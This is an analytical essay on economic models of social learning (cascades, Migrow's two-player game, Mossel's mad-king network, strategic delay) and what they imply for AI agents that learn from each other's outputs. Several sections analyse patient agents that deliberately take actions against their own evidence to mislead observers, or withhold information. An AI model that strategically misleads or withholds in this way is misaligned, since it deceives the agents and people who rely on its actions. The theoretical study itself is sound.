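# Do AI agents that learn from each other's actions behave myopically? Patience, withheld information and training data

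## Learning from what others do: the model and the question

Social learning means changing one's beliefs by watching what others do, seeing how their choices turn out, or talking with them. For example, a diner might pick the fuller of two restaurants, or a patient waiting for a transplant might refuse a good kidney because patients higher on the list refused it. In the early 1990s, economists began to build formal models of social learning in which many agents reason from one another's choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the three decades of theory that followed.

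When the agents in such a model act more than once, the modeller has to decide how far ahead they look. Most modellers assume the agents are myopic, meaning that each takes the action with the highest expected payoff now, given what it currently knows. A patient agent also counts later payoffs. It may choose differently because its action changes what others do next, and it learns from that. Whether this difference matters for AI systems that learn from each other's outputs depends on some details of the model, most of which a small example can show.

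### An example with 70% signals

One of two products, A and B, is better. The state is the hidden fact that determines which action is right, in this case which product is better. At the start, A and B are equally likely to be the better product. Agents arrive one at a time. Each draws a private signal, a noisy piece of evidence that no other agent sees, which indicates the better product with probability 0.7 and the worse one with probability 0.3. Each agent also sees which product every earlier agent chose, but not their signals. It then chooses a product and earns 1 for the better one or 0 for the other, so its best action is to choose the product it thinks is more likely to be better.

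Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. The odds on A start at 1 to 1. A signal for A multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a signal for B multiplies them by 3/7. A signal for A and a signal for B cancel out, so the odds depend only on how many more signals there are for one than for the other.

The first agent follows its signal. Suppose it chooses A. Every later agent can then infer that it drew a signal for A. If the second agent also draws a signal for A, it chooses A. If it draws a signal for B, its odds are even. Suppose an agent with even odds follows its own signal. Banerjee (1992) adopts this tie-breaking rule in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* because it keeps copying to a minimum. Under this rule, if the second agent chooses A, later agents can infer that it also drew a signal for A.

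The third agent sees two choices of A and draws a signal for B. Its odds on A are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, which is a probability of 0.7, so it chooses A. If it had drawn a signal for A, the probability would have been about 0.93 and it would also have chosen A. Because the third agent chooses A whichever signal it draws, the fourth agent learns nothing from that choice. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position as the third and chooses A too, as does everyone after it.

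This is an information cascade, in which agents rationally ignore their own signals and follow earlier actions. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines a cascade as a situation in which an agent's action no longer depends on its private signal. Observers then can't infer the signal from the action, as they could before the cascade began. In the example, the public record therefore still contains only two signals' worth of evidence after a thousand choices of A. One public report in favour of B, no more informative than a single private signal, would be enough to make the next agent's choice depend on its own signal again.

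The tie-breaking rule changes the numbers but not the behaviour. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, an undecided agent tosses a coin. A second choice of A is then weaker evidence, because it may have come from a toss. After a first choice of A, the second agent also chooses A with probability 0.85 if A is better and 0.65 if B is. The third agent, holding its signal for B, puts about 0.57 on A instead of 0.7, and still chooses A. The rule has more effect on how often the crowd ends up wrong. With coin tosses and signals that are right 70% of the time, their formula gives a wrong cascade about 25% of the time. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) has agents act on their own signals until the tallies differ by two, and its formula gives about 16%. If agents could see each other's signals as well as their actions, the error would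 shrink towards zero as the line grew longer.

In Banerjee's own example, a hundred diners choose between two restaurants, initially thinking A very slightly more likely to be the better one (51% to 49%). Ninety-nine of them get signals that B is better, but the one with a signal for A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels the first one's, so she relies on the initial odds and chooses A, and all the rest follow. If she had followed her own signal, the third diner would have chosen B, and so would everyone after that. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the others a herd externality. She has no reason to avoid it, because their choices don't affect her own dinner.

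### Cascades and withholding

The third agent in the example chooses A because it is the best choice given what the agent knows. This hides the agent's signal from everyone behind it, but the loss of information is a by-product, not a deliberate attempt to withhold evidence. An agent that cared only about the present would make the same choice.

An agent withholds when it picks an action that hides its signal, or delays acting, because of how others would respond. For example, suppose the first agent, which has no history to look at, gets a signal for B. Choosing B has an expected payoff of 0.7 and reveals the signal. Choosing A regardless of its signal has an expected payoff of 0.3 and hides it. Giving up 0.4 makes sense only if a later gain makes up for it.

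The discount factor, δ, is the weight the agent puts on the next period's payoff, from 0 to just under 1. The period after that gets a weight of δ², and so on. At δ = 0 the agent is fully myopic, and no later gain can make up for the loss today. If the agent will choose again in every future period, it can always earn 0.7 a period by following its own signal, and it can never earn more than 1. Hiding the signal can therefore add at most 0.3 to each later period. The present value of that gain is at most 0.3 × δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 0.4 lost today only when δ is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Whether hiding the signal is worthwhile above that level depends on how the other agents would react, but below it no reaction would justify the loss.

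The log of actions shows a row of As in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know what information the agent had, work out its myopic best response (the action with the highest expected payoff at that moment), and check whether the agent took it. An agent in a cascade takes its myopic best response, while an agent that withholds information by choosing the other product does not. So when researchers report that language-model agents all choose the same option, that alone is not evidence that the agents are strategic or patient.

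### Acting once and acting repeatedly

In the models of 1992 each agent acts exactly once, in a fixed order. Banerjee also rules out waiting. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, kept the one-shot sequence but let agents differ in their tastes. In the 1996 working version, Smith and Sørensen had shown that crowds can settle on the wrong action only if there is a cap on how strong a private signal can be. (In the example the cap is a factor of 7/3. Without one, somebody eventually draws a signal strong enough to overturn the crowd.)

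An agent that acts once has no later payoff to weigh, so an agent with δ = 0.99 behaves just like one with δ = 0. Bikhchandani and colleagues also observed in 1992 that later choices do not affect an agent's payoff, so it has no incentive to try to influence them. Patience matters only if agents can choose when to make their single move. A patient agent may then wait to watch the others first, even if nobody is watching it.

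In a repeated-action game, the same agents choose in every period and observe each other's past actions. *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2015) gives the example of parents who decide each night whether to lay their baby to sleep on its back or its stomach. They can see what other parents do, but they get no direct feedback on whether they chose well. If one parent switches tonight and a neighbour notices and reconsiders what to do tomorrow, the first parent then learns something from the neighbour's choice. *Strategic Observational Learning* (Migrow, 2022) describes this as a feedback loop in which my choice changes your beliefs and later actions, and so changes how much I can learn from you.

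Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2023), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, set the game up in a general form. Each agent receives a fresh private signal every period, sees its neighbours' past actions, and picks the strategy that maximises

(1 − δ) × (u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …),

where u₁, u₂ and so on are its expected payoffs in each period, and the factor in front only rescales the total. With δ = 0 just the current payoff survives. With δ above 0 the agent may take a loss now if its action will draw more information out of its neighbours later. Patience can also work the other way: Mossel and colleagues construct a case in which ordinary people hide their signals so that a well-informed king will go on revealing what he learns.

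Repetition alone isn't enough, however. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a variant in which the first agent moves, then the first and second, then the first, second and third, and so on without end, with each agent watching only those ahead of it. Every agent acts repeatedly, but the first never sees anyone, so it sticks to its original choice. The second knows this and sticks to its own, and cascades form as before. However patient an agent in this line is, it gains nothing from influencing those who watch it, because nothing they do ever affects what it sees. For influence to be useful, the agent must act again and their reactions must reach it, directly or through others.

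All of these models also assume that an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and the state, not on what anyone else does. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with shopkeepers who sell the same new product in separate markets. Each wants to know how strong demand is and learns from the prices the others set, but they don't compete for customers. If the shops were on the same street, the assumption would fail. A shopkeeper who revealed that demand was strong would invite competition, so she would have a reason to hide it even if she set her price only once and never learned anything from her rivals. The claim that an agent cares about its observers only when it acts repeatedly therefore holds only under this assumption.

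### Why most models assume myopia

In the 70% example, an observer can easily infer an agent's signal from its action because everyone knows that each agent picks the likelier product. This stops working when patient agents play a repeated game. An agent might choose A because its signal favoured A, or because its signal favoured B and it plans to provoke some reaction. To interpret the choice, the observer has to know the agent's plan. But the plan depends on how the agent expects the observer to interpret the choice, which depends on what the observer believes about the agent's beliefs, and so on. Both Migrow and Huang et al. give these higher-order beliefs as the reason patient agents are hard to analyse.

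Harel and colleagues assume that agents are myopic to keep their model tractable. They say most of the literature does the same, either explicitly or by positing a continuum of agents, each so small that its action affects nobody. They also argue that working out how one's own action will change what others later reveal takes a level of sophistication that seems unrealistic in many applications.

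Even the myopic version, in which players never change a guess to manipulate what others do later, is hard to solve. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) put people in groups of eight to guess the majority colour of an urn over twenty rounds. They call the case in which players see each other's guesses but not each other's signals "analytically intractable", and simulate it with myopic players. When each signal is right 60% of the time, the simulated players are right 90% of the time by the last round. A player who saw only its own signals would be right 81% of the time, and a group that shared all its signals would be right more than 99% of the time.

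The experimenters paid participants for one round drawn at random. They note that if they had paid only for the last round, players could in principle have spent all the earlier rounds broadcasting their signals to each other. So whether a player benefits from looking ahead depends partly on how the reward is designed.

These are fairly weak reasons to think that agents are myopic. Tractability is a good reason for a theorist to assume that agents are short-sighted, but it isn't evidence that they are. The argument from sophistication is an empirical claim about people, and it may not apply to a system that can reason at length about how others will read its output. Migrow gives the assumption some theoretical support, with a symmetric two-player game in which myopic play is an equilibrium (neither player gains by departing from it alone) at every level of patience. But in the infinite version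 of the game, that equilibrium disappears once the signal structure is asymmetric.

### Three ways AI systems learn from each other's actions

AI systems that learn from one another's outputs may have the patience and influence that these models assume, or myopia may be a fair default for them. Which is true probably differs between three settings.

Many agents in a single deployment can read each other's actions. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), language-model agents pick items from a shared catalogue in sequence, and their recommendations feed the popularity counts that later agents see. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. An agent that sees 2 of its 10 contacts share the post almost never shares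 it, while one that sees 20 of 100 share it does so far more often. "Cascade" has a looser meaning in that paper: a chain of shares spreading through a network, even if no agent ignores a private signal. Agents in such deployments run at the same time, so others' reactions to an agent's action can affect that agent while it is still working.

In another setting, a developer logs what a deployed model does and trains the next model on the logs. The later model is the observer, and by the time it reacts, the earlier one may be out of service. The earlier model then looks like the agent at the head of the survey's line, which acts repeatedly while others watch and gets no information back from them. Its position looks different if the two models count as one continuing agent, or if the developer is the one who cares about the outcome, but it isn't obvious that either is true.

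The remaining setting is competition between developers, where one company trains its model on the outputs of another's, a technique called distillation. The company is the natural choice of agent here. It lasts and plans ahead, so one wouldn't assume it is myopic. But it also loses business when a rival catches up, like the shopkeepers on one street. If a company restricts its model's outputs, that is therefore only weak evidence that patience leads agents to withhold information in a repeated-action game, because the company would have reason to restrict them even if it never expected to learn anything from the rival in return.

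## When a patient agent acts against its best guess to learn more

When a patient agent in a repeated-action game takes an action it thinks is probably wrong, its neighbours don't know that the action went against its evidence. They revise their beliefs, and their next actions may then depend on their private signals when they otherwise wouldn't have.

Suppose an agent thinks A is the better product with probability 0.6. Choosing B lowers its expected payoff by 0.2 this period. If its neighbours' reactions then let it choose correctly 70% of the time instead of 60%, it gains 0.1 in each later period, which is worth 0.1 × δ/(1 − δ) today, where δ is its discount factor. Choosing B therefore breaks even at δ = 2/3. Huang and colleagues prove that an agent close enough to certainty always takes its myopic action, since it would otherwise give up a lot of payoff to learn very little.

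The agent must also consider what it would learn by choosing A. If its neighbours' next actions would reveal just as much after A as after B, choosing B gives it no extra information. Most of this section is about when this happens.

Modellers assume that each state has exactly one right action, so an agent that wants to tell its neighbours more than its best guess has to risk a mistake. *The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) explains why. If two actions were equally good in some state, an agent could send a message by choosing between them, without risking a mistake.

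Economists already knew of a related incentive from games in which agents learn by trying things out. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) studied a group whose members each choose between a safe option with a known average payoff and a risky one with an unknown average payoff. Members learn from one another's trials of the risky option. Each is tempted to let the others experiment, but the prospect of their future experiments also encourages it to experiment more now, because that brings the extra information sooner. Everyone in that game sees the results of every trial, so nobody can mislead anyone. When only actions are public, an observer has to guess what evidence lay behind them, and a patient agent can take advantage of that guess.

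### Two players who disagree

Migrow works this out for two players, whom I'll call Anna and Ben here only in the sense that the mathematics needs two names.

 

The state can be any number, positive or negative. Anna and Ben each get only one signal, at the start, which is the state plus some noise. In every round they simultaneously choose +1 or −1 and then see each other's choice. The myopic action is +1 for a player who expects the state to be positive and −1 for one who expects it to be negative.

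Suppose the state is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in each signal has variance 1. Someone who knew both signals would expect the state to be a third of their sum. The best action given both signals is therefore +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

In the first round each player follows the sign of their own signal. In two thirds of games the signs match, so both players choose the same action and have nothing left to learn. In the other third they choose different actions. Suppose Anna's signal is negative and Ben's is positive.

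Anna now knows that Ben's signal is above zero, but not how far above. Given her own signal s, Ben's has a normal distribution with mean s/2 and variance 1.5, and she can rule out the part below zero. If her signal is −0.5, she expects his to be about 0.89, which outweighs hers, so she switches to +1. A more negative signal also makes her expect a smaller signal from Ben. If hers is −1, she expects his to be about 0.82, so she stays at −1. Her signal and her estimate of his balance when hers is about −0.84, which is her threshold for the second round. By symmetry, Ben stays at +1 if his signal is above 0.84 and switches to −1 if it is below.

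Here is how the game goes if Anna's signal is −0.3 and Ben's is 0.7.

| Round | Thresholds (Anna, Ben) | Anna plays | Ben plays | What the actions reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | −1 | +1 | Anna's signal is below 0, Ben's is above 0 |
| 2 | −0.84, 0.84 | +1 | −1 | Anna's is between −0.84 and 0, Ben's is between 0 and 0.84 |
| 3 | −0.40, 0.40 | +1 | +1 | Anna's is between −0.40 and 0, Ben's is between 0.40 and 0.84 |

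In the second round each player switches to the other's action, so they still disagree. In the third they agree on +1, which is correct given their signals, since −0.3 and 0.7 add up to 0.4. If both had kept their actions in the second round, the next thresholds would have been about −1.42 and 1.42. Whether they switch or not, each disagreement narrows the range in which the other player's signal can lie. Migrow proves that the players have zero probability of disagreeing for ever.

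### Why equally informed players gain nothing by deviating

Anna and Ben have both been myopic so far. Migrow's first theorem is that myopic play is an equilibrium in a symmetric game however patient the players are, even if one is more patient than the other. A game is symmetric if positive and negative states are equally likely and both players' signals come from the same distribution, which treats positive and negative states alike.

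The proof depends on what the players learn when they agree. Because their thresholds are mirror images, two players who choose +1 in the same round must have signals that add up to more than zero. In the second round, for example, Anna's signal must be above −0.84 and Ben's above 0.84. They then know which action is right, which is all they care about, even though they don't know each other's exact signals.

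Now suppose Anna's signal is −1. Her myopic action in the second round is −1, but she considers playing +1, hoping to get more information from Ben. He chooses at the same time, so she can't affect his action in this round.

If his signal is below 0.84, he plays −1. Anna then knows that the sum is below −0.16 and that −1 is right. She would have learned this anyway, so her mistake gained her nothing.

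If Ben's signal is above 0.84, he plays +1. Had Anna played −1, they would have disagreed, and in the next round she would have found out whether his signal was above 1.42. Instead Ben sees that they both played +1. He concludes that Anna's signal is above −0.84 and that +1 is right, and he plays +1 from then on whatever his exact signal. Anna has given up some expected payoff and can no longer learn from Ben's actions, just when she had something to learn from them. The opposite pretence, acting as if a weak negative signal were a strong one, fails for the same reason.

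Anna could try to restart the conversation by going back to −1. Ben would be surprised, because under myopic play nobody abandons an agreed action. The standard definition of equilibrium for such games doesn't restrict what he believes after a move he thought impossible, so the modeller has to choose a rule for his beliefs. Migrow considers two. Under the first, Ben treats the move as a slip and ignores it, so he continues to play +1. Under the second, he discards his last conclusion about Anna and reinterprets her latest move as the one she should have made before. Anna then ends up where she would have been without the pretence, but one round later and after making a mistake.

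Myopic play is an equilibrium under both rules. Both rules are reasonable, but the theorem doesn't cover every way Ben might react. If a surprise led him to reveal more than he otherwise would, a detour might be worthwhile. For a real system, one would want to know how observers respond to unexpected behaviour.

### Other equilibria of the symmetric game

Even when myopic play is an equilibrium, patient players might settle on a different equilibrium. Migrow rules this out for two families of strategies. In the simpler family, each player has a single threshold per round, and the two players' strategies mirror each other.

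Suppose both players expected Anna to switch in the second round whenever her signal was above −1, instead of −0.84, and expected Ben's threshold to be 1. If Anna's signal is exactly −1, she is supposed to play +1 although −1 looks better. But whatever she plays, she will learn from Ben's action in this round whether his signal is above or below 1, which is exactly what she needs to know. She therefore plays −1, so these thresholds are not an equilibrium.

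In the other family of strategies, a player can choose one action for both very low and very high signals and the other action for signals in between. This also fails, because players with the most extreme signals are too confident to choose the action that looks wrong to them.

Migrow points out that players who aren't restricted to thresholds could encode their signals in patterns of actions, but he doesn't determine whether this can be an equilibrium. He shows that among threshold equilibria, only the myopic one always leads the players to the action they would have chosen if they had pooled their signals. So if Anna and Ben settled on another threshold equilibrium, their patience would sometimes lead them to agree on the wrong action.

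Results from other games suggest that we shouldn't expect a unique equilibrium in general. *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) covers two-player games in which, as here, neither player's payoff depends on the other's action. It proves that if each player's information is valuable to the other, then as the players become more patient, equilibria can come close to any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone. The players can't talk, so they exchange information by encoding it in their actions. Knowing that players are very patient therefore doesn't tell us whether they will share nearly everything they know or do little better than they would alone.

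Drakopoulos (2011), in *Observational Learning with Finite Memory*, found something similar for agents who act once each, in sequence. Such agents would normally have no reason to care about their observers, but he assumes they are altruistic. Each also wants later agents to choose correctly, with a weight of δ on the next agent, δ² on the one after that, and so on. If each agent sees only the choice just before its own, and signals are symmetric and can be arbitrarily strong, myopic play is again an equilibrium at every δ.

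When δ is below 1/2, the myopic equilibrium is the only one. Above 1/2, Drakopoulos constructs another, in which an occasional agent, at a position everyone knows, deliberately chooses the action it believes is wrong. The next agent expects this and takes it into account when interpreting the choice. Choosing the action it thought was right would therefore mislead the contrarian's successors, and it cares about them enough not to do so. The group does worse in this equilibrium because some of its members keep choosing wrongly forever. So in this game, symmetry guarantees that a myopic equilibrium exists, but patient agents may play a different one.

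### Why unequally informed players deviate

Migrow's second theorem is that in an infinite game without symmetry, myopic play is never an equilibrium, for any δ above zero. "Without symmetry" means that two signals lying exactly on Anna's and Ben's second-round thresholds don't cancel out. In the symmetric game they do, because the thresholds are −0.84 and 0.84.

Suppose Ben's signal now has a noise variance of 4, while Anna's stays at 1. Anna's signal now deserves four times the weight of Ben's, so the right action depends on the sign of 4 × (Anna's signal) + (Ben's signal). After they disagree in the first round, Anna's threshold is about −0.405 and Ben's is about 3.43. Ben knows Anna is better informed, so he gives way unless his own signal is very strong. The thresholds don't cancel out, because 4 × (−0.405) + 3.43 is about 1.8.

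Suppose Anna's signal is −0.42, just beyond her threshold, so her myopic action is −1. If Ben's signal is below 3.43, he also plays −1, and under myopic play they both repeat −1 forever. But if his signal is between 1.68 and 3.43, their combined evidence favours +1. Anna puts the chance of this at about 31%. Unlike in the symmetric game, she may still have something to learn after they agree, because Ben may just have deferred to her.

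So she considers playing +1 instead. If Ben's signal is above 3.43, he plays +1 and she does best to follow him from the next round on, whatever she has just done, so her only loss is from this round's action. If his signal is below 3.43, he plays −1, sees that they still disagree, and reaches the slightly wrong conclusion that her signal is between −0.405 and 0.

Ben's third-round action now depends on his signal again. He plays +1 if his signal is above about 0.80 and −1 if it is below. Anna plays −1 in that round, which is still her best guess. If Ben plays −1 too, she knows that −1 is right. If he plays +1, his signal must be between 0.80 and 3.43. She then expects it to be about 1.84, more than the 1.68 needed to outweigh her own, so she switches to +1. She uses his fourth-round action, which depends on whether his signal is above or below about 1.48, to decide whether to stay at +1.

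Suppose the payoff in each round is the action multiplied by the state. Playing +1 in the second round lowers Anna's average payoff in that round by about 0.014, but raises it by about 0.021 in the fourth round and about 0.049 in every round after that. With δ = 0.9, the gains discounted to the second round total about 0.37, or 27 times the loss. Playing +1 increases her total discounted payoff if δ is above roughly 0.47.

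If her signal were −0.41, even closer to the threshold, the mistake would cost only about 0.004, and a δ of about 0.3 would be enough. Migrow's general proof takes this to the limit. Let ε be the distance between a player's signal and the threshold, and π(ε) the expected cost of taking the wrong action. The net gain from deviating is at least

−π(ε) + δᴷ × q′ × (1 − q) × Δ.

Here q is the probability that the other player's signal is beyond their own threshold, in which case the deviating player learns nothing. If it isn't, q′ is the probability that it falls in the range where agreement would have been a mistake. Δ is the benefit of discovering this, and K is the number of rounds it takes. As ε shrinks, the cost of deviating goes to zero, because a player on the threshold is indifferent between the two actions, but the benefit doesn't shrink. So however impatient the players are, as long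 as δ isn't zero, deviating is worthwhile for signals close enough to the threshold.

K is larger when the players are more alike. Two players whose signals are almost equally good must play many rounds before either learns anything useful from the deviation. If the game ends before then, myopic play can still be an equilibrium, and Migrow notes that this happens in finite games between sufficiently similar players. An infinite game always has enough rounds, but the δᴷ in the formula can make the benefit tiny.

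### How much the second theorem supports

Exact symmetry requires the two players to have equally good signals and no initial lean towards either action. Two people or two AI systems with different information will almost never meet both conditions, so the second theorem covers far more situations than the first. If that theorem also holds for larger groups, then the myopic assumption is, strictly speaking, nearly always wrong for patient agents in a repeated-action game.

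The theorem guarantees that some signals make deviation worthwhile, but it sets no minimum on how common they are. It therefore gives little help with the more important question of how wrong the myopic model is. In the example with unequal noise and δ = 0.9, Anna gains from this deviation when her signal is between about −0.46 and −0.405, which happens about 1.4% of the time. Other signals might justify other deviations, so this isn't an estimate of how often patient players depart from myopic play. But the example does show that a model can fail the theorem's test and still predict most actions correctly.

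The theorem also does not show what patient players do instead. Anna's deviation works because Ben expects her to be myopic. If he knew that she sometimes played +1 with a signal of −0.42, he would interpret +1 differently and change his next threshold, which would change what she could gain. The actual equilibrium depends on these adjustments, and it could be close to myopic play or far from it.

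The proof also covers only two players, who each get a single signal. In Huang and colleagues' model, agents receive new signals every period, so Anna could often learn what she wanted to know just by waiting. In a large group, one agent's deviation might reach many observers or go unnoticed among everyone else's actions. The two-player proof doesn't show which effect is stronger.

The result has had little public scrutiny. Migrow posted the paper in December 2022 and revised it in January 2023, and the University of Edinburgh's research listings still describe it as a preprint. Huang and colleagues mention it in a footnote, but report only that myopic play isn't an equilibrium "under some assumptions on the signal structure". Readers can still check the central step by hand, as in the example above, where a player near the threshold loses almost nothing by deviating and may learn something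 valuable. So I'm more confident that the incentive exists than I am in any guess about its size.

 

Patience can also make an agent reveal more of its own information. In *Do Informational Cascades Happen with Non-myopic Agents?* (Bistritz, Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2019), one randomly chosen player each turn either buys a product and leaves the market or stays and waits. A good product is worth 1 and a bad one −1.

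Suppose signals are right 70% of the time and earlier players have revealed two good ones. A player with a bad signal still thinks the product is good with probability 0.7, so buying is worth 0.4 to her. If she is myopic, she buys, and her choice doesn't reveal her signal, as with the third agent in the 70% example. If she is patient, she may wait. Waiting is worth at most 0.7 × δ, since at best she learns the truth by her next turn and buys only if the product is good. Waiting can therefore be better than buying only if δ is above about 0.57. If players with good signals buy and players with bad signals wait, each choice reveals the player's signal.

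Bistritz and colleagues found equilibria of this kind numerically when players were patient enough. But they proved that at any fixed δ below 1, a cascade becomes almost certain as the number of players grows, and only a small share of players reveal their signals before it starts. In a big market, a patient player's actions may therefore reveal more than a myopic player's without adding much to what players learn overall.

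Neither game has an agent that keeps quiet to protect what it knows. The patient buyer reveals a signal that a myopic buyer would have hidden. Anna misleads Ben slightly about the strength of her signal, but her action still depends on it, since she plays −1 if it is strongly negative and +1 if it is weak. If Ben knew her new threshold, he could learn roughly as much from her choice as before. She deviates to get information from him, and would do so even if she didn't mind him knowing her exact signal.

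## When a patient agent keeps its information to itself

Anna misled Ben to learn more from him, not to protect what she knew. Economists have models in which patient agents keep quiet, but the agents do so for very different reasons. Some are afraid of losing a source of information, some would rather see others move first, and some are competing for the same reward. These models don't show that withholding is the standard result when patient agents watch each other, and how well economists have established it depends on the agents' reason.

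### The mad king

Mossel and colleagues use the example of a king to show that patience can stop a group from learning. The king sees the choices of a regent, a small court and a very large number of ordinary people. The regent sees the choices of the king and a bureaucracy much larger than the court. The courtiers and the people see only the king's choices, and the bureaucrats see only the regent's.

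Everyone gets one signal at the start about whether A or B is the right action. Signals for B are much stronger than signals for A. A signal for A multiplies the odds on A by about 2.7, while a signal for B divides them by about 14. So about 95% of people get a signal for A if A is right, and about 35% do if B is right.

In the equilibrium, the people all choose B for two rounds, whatever their signals. If any of them chooses A in those rounds, the king will play A from then on, so nobody can learn anything more from him.

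| Round | Regent | King | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows his own signal | Follows his own signal | Choose B |
| 2 | Takes the likelier action, having seen the bureaucracy | Takes the likelier action, having seen the court | Choose B |
| 3 | Repeats his round 2 action | Copies the regent's round 2 action | Copy the king's round 2 action |
| 4 onwards | Repeats it | Repeats it | Copy the king |

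A woman among the people who has a signal for A thinks A is right with probability 0.73, so choosing B in the first round lowers her expected payoff by 0.46. If she chooses A, she will never learn more than her own signal and the king's first action, and will be right about 87% of the time. If she obeys by choosing B, she will eventually learn what the bureaucracy knows. Even if that made her right every time from the third round on, obeying would be worthwhile only if her discount factor δ were above about 0.9.

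Obeying is harder for her in the second round. If the king's first action was A, she now thinks A is right with probability 0.88, and choosing B lowers her chance of being right that round by 0.76. She also has less to lose by disobeying, because she will still see the king's second action, which draws on the court. If that action lets her be right 99% of the time, disobeying loses her only one percentage point of accuracy, and she obeys only if δ is above about 0.987. If the court is good enough to make her right 99.9% of the time, δ has to be above about 0.9987. Mossel and colleagues therefore need people whose patience is enormous relative to the size of the court, and a bureaucracy that is larger still.

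From the third round on, the people only copy the king, so he never learns anything from them. If the bureaucracy's signals happen to be misleading, everyone can settle permanently on the wrong action, and adding more people doesn't make this less likely.

Myopic agents learn on the same network. In the first round they follow their signals, so the king sees either about 95% or about 35% of them choose A. With a few hundred subjects, he can hardly mistake one share for the other. Agents who are forward-looking but discount the future heavily also learn.

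The example proves that patience can make a group learn less, but the lasting harm is small because the equilibrium requires a very large bureaucracy, which is rarely wrong. Most of the harm to the people occurs in the first two rounds, when all of them choose wrongly if A is right.

A more serious problem is whether the people should believe the king's threat. Mossel and colleagues prove that nobody gains by being the only one to depart from these strategies, so they form a Nash equilibrium. Since nobody ever disobeys, the king never has to carry out his threat, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't require that he would want to. The stricter concept of perfect Bayesian equilibrium does require this, because each player's strategy must be the best one available after every possible history, given reasonable beliefs.

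Mossel and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that their equilibrium meets this standard, and they suspect it doesn't. To punish someone, the king would have to play A forever, even after the regent had shown him that B was almost certainly right. He would lose nearly his whole payoff in every round. He also has no reason to want silence, since he would learn more if the people followed their signals. If the people realised this, the threat would no longer deter them.

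Whether the group learns also depends on the network. Mossel and colleagues prove that an infinite group learns the right action in every equilibrium, however patient its members are, if the network meets two conditions: nobody sees more than some fixed number of others, and whenever one agent sees another, a short chain of observation leads back. The king's network breaks the first condition because he sees all of the people, however many there are. In a network that meets both conditions, agents might still hide their signals for a while, but they couldn't permanently keep the group from the right answer.

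### Waiting to see what others do

An agent that can choose when to act can keep its information to itself even without a threat. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, studied firms that decide when to make a single irreversible investment. Ohio State University lecture notes on the model describe an economy in recession, where some firms come across risky but promising projects. More firms find such projects if the economy is about to recover, so having one is good news about the economy. Other firms learn this news only if the firm with the project invests.

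In an example with two firms, a recovery has probability 0.5. Each firm has a project with probability 0.7 if a recovery is coming and 0.3 if it isn't. A project costs 0.6 and pays 1 in a recovery and nothing otherwise. A firm with a project therefore puts the chance of recovery at 0.7 and expects a profit of 0.1 from investing now.

Suppose the firm expects the other firm to invest immediately if that firm has a project. It could then wait one period and invest only if the other firm did. The other firm invests 58% of the time, and the chance of recovery is then about 0.84, which gives an expected profit of about 0.245. Waiting is therefore worth 0.58 × 0.245, or 0.142, before discounting. This is better than the 0.1 from investing immediately if the discount factor δ is above about 0.70.

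But if both firms wait for each other, neither learns anything, and each would do better to invest now. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm with a project invests immediately with a probability that makes the other indifferent between investing and waiting. If δ is 0.9, that probability is about 0.78.

A firm that waits and sees no investment lowers its estimate of the chance of recovery to 0.58, below the 0.6 it needs to break even, so it never invests. When a recovery is coming and both firms have projects, there is about a 5% chance that both wait, take each other's inaction as bad news, and never invest.

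Because each firm is indifferent between investing and waiting, it expects a profit of 0.1, the same as if it couldn't see the other firm. According to the Ohio State University notes, the loss from delay equals everything the firms could have gained by watching each other. If the firms could agree that one would go first, the leader would still expect 0.1 and the follower would expect 0.128.

Adding more firms doesn't solve the problem. Chamley and Gale found that, once there are enough firms, adding more only increases the number that delay. With very many firms, low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. When periods are very short, so that firms can react quickly, the game ends quickly and investment can collapse through a form of herding. This kind of collapse can't happen when periods are long enough.

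Other models of delay have different outcomes. Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey describes a later model of Chamley's in which every agent can invest and also gets a direct signal about the state, and there is no general bias towards investing too little. The survey also describes a model by Zhang (1997) in which some agents have better information than others. The best-informed agent has the least to gain from waiting, so it acts first, and everyone else immediately copies it. Until then, agents can infer how good the others' information is from how long nobody has acted, so an agent that delays may still reveal something.

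Delay of this kind is a well-established result. Chamley and Gale's equilibrium is the only symmetric one, and it is perfect Bayesian, so it doesn't depend on an empty threat. The firm waits to see what the other firm does, and deprives others of information only as a side effect. It would be at least as willing to wait if the other firm couldn't see its actions.

The result also depends on the investment being irreversible. In a repeated-action game like Anna and Ben's, an agent acts in every period and can choose a different action in the next, so it has no irreversible decision to postpone.

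### Leaving the experiments to others

Agents can also deprive each other of information by not producing it. In the experimentation game of Bolton and Harris, for example, each player would like the others to sacrifice payoffs to try the risky option.

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) presents a version in which the extent of this free-riding is easy to calculate. In its example, health authorities must choose between an established drug and a new one, which is either much better or useless. A single success proves that the new drug works. Until then, each failure makes everyone more pessimistic, and eventually they go back to the old drug.

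Let s be the average payoff from the old drug and g the average payoff from a new drug that works. Let μ be the rate at which the authorities discount the future, divided by the rate at which a working drug produces successes. If N authorities cooperate, they should give up when the probability that the new drug works falls to

p = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs).

Setting N to 1 gives the right stopping point for an authority acting alone. A myopic authority stops sooner, at s/g, because it ignores the value of what it might learn.

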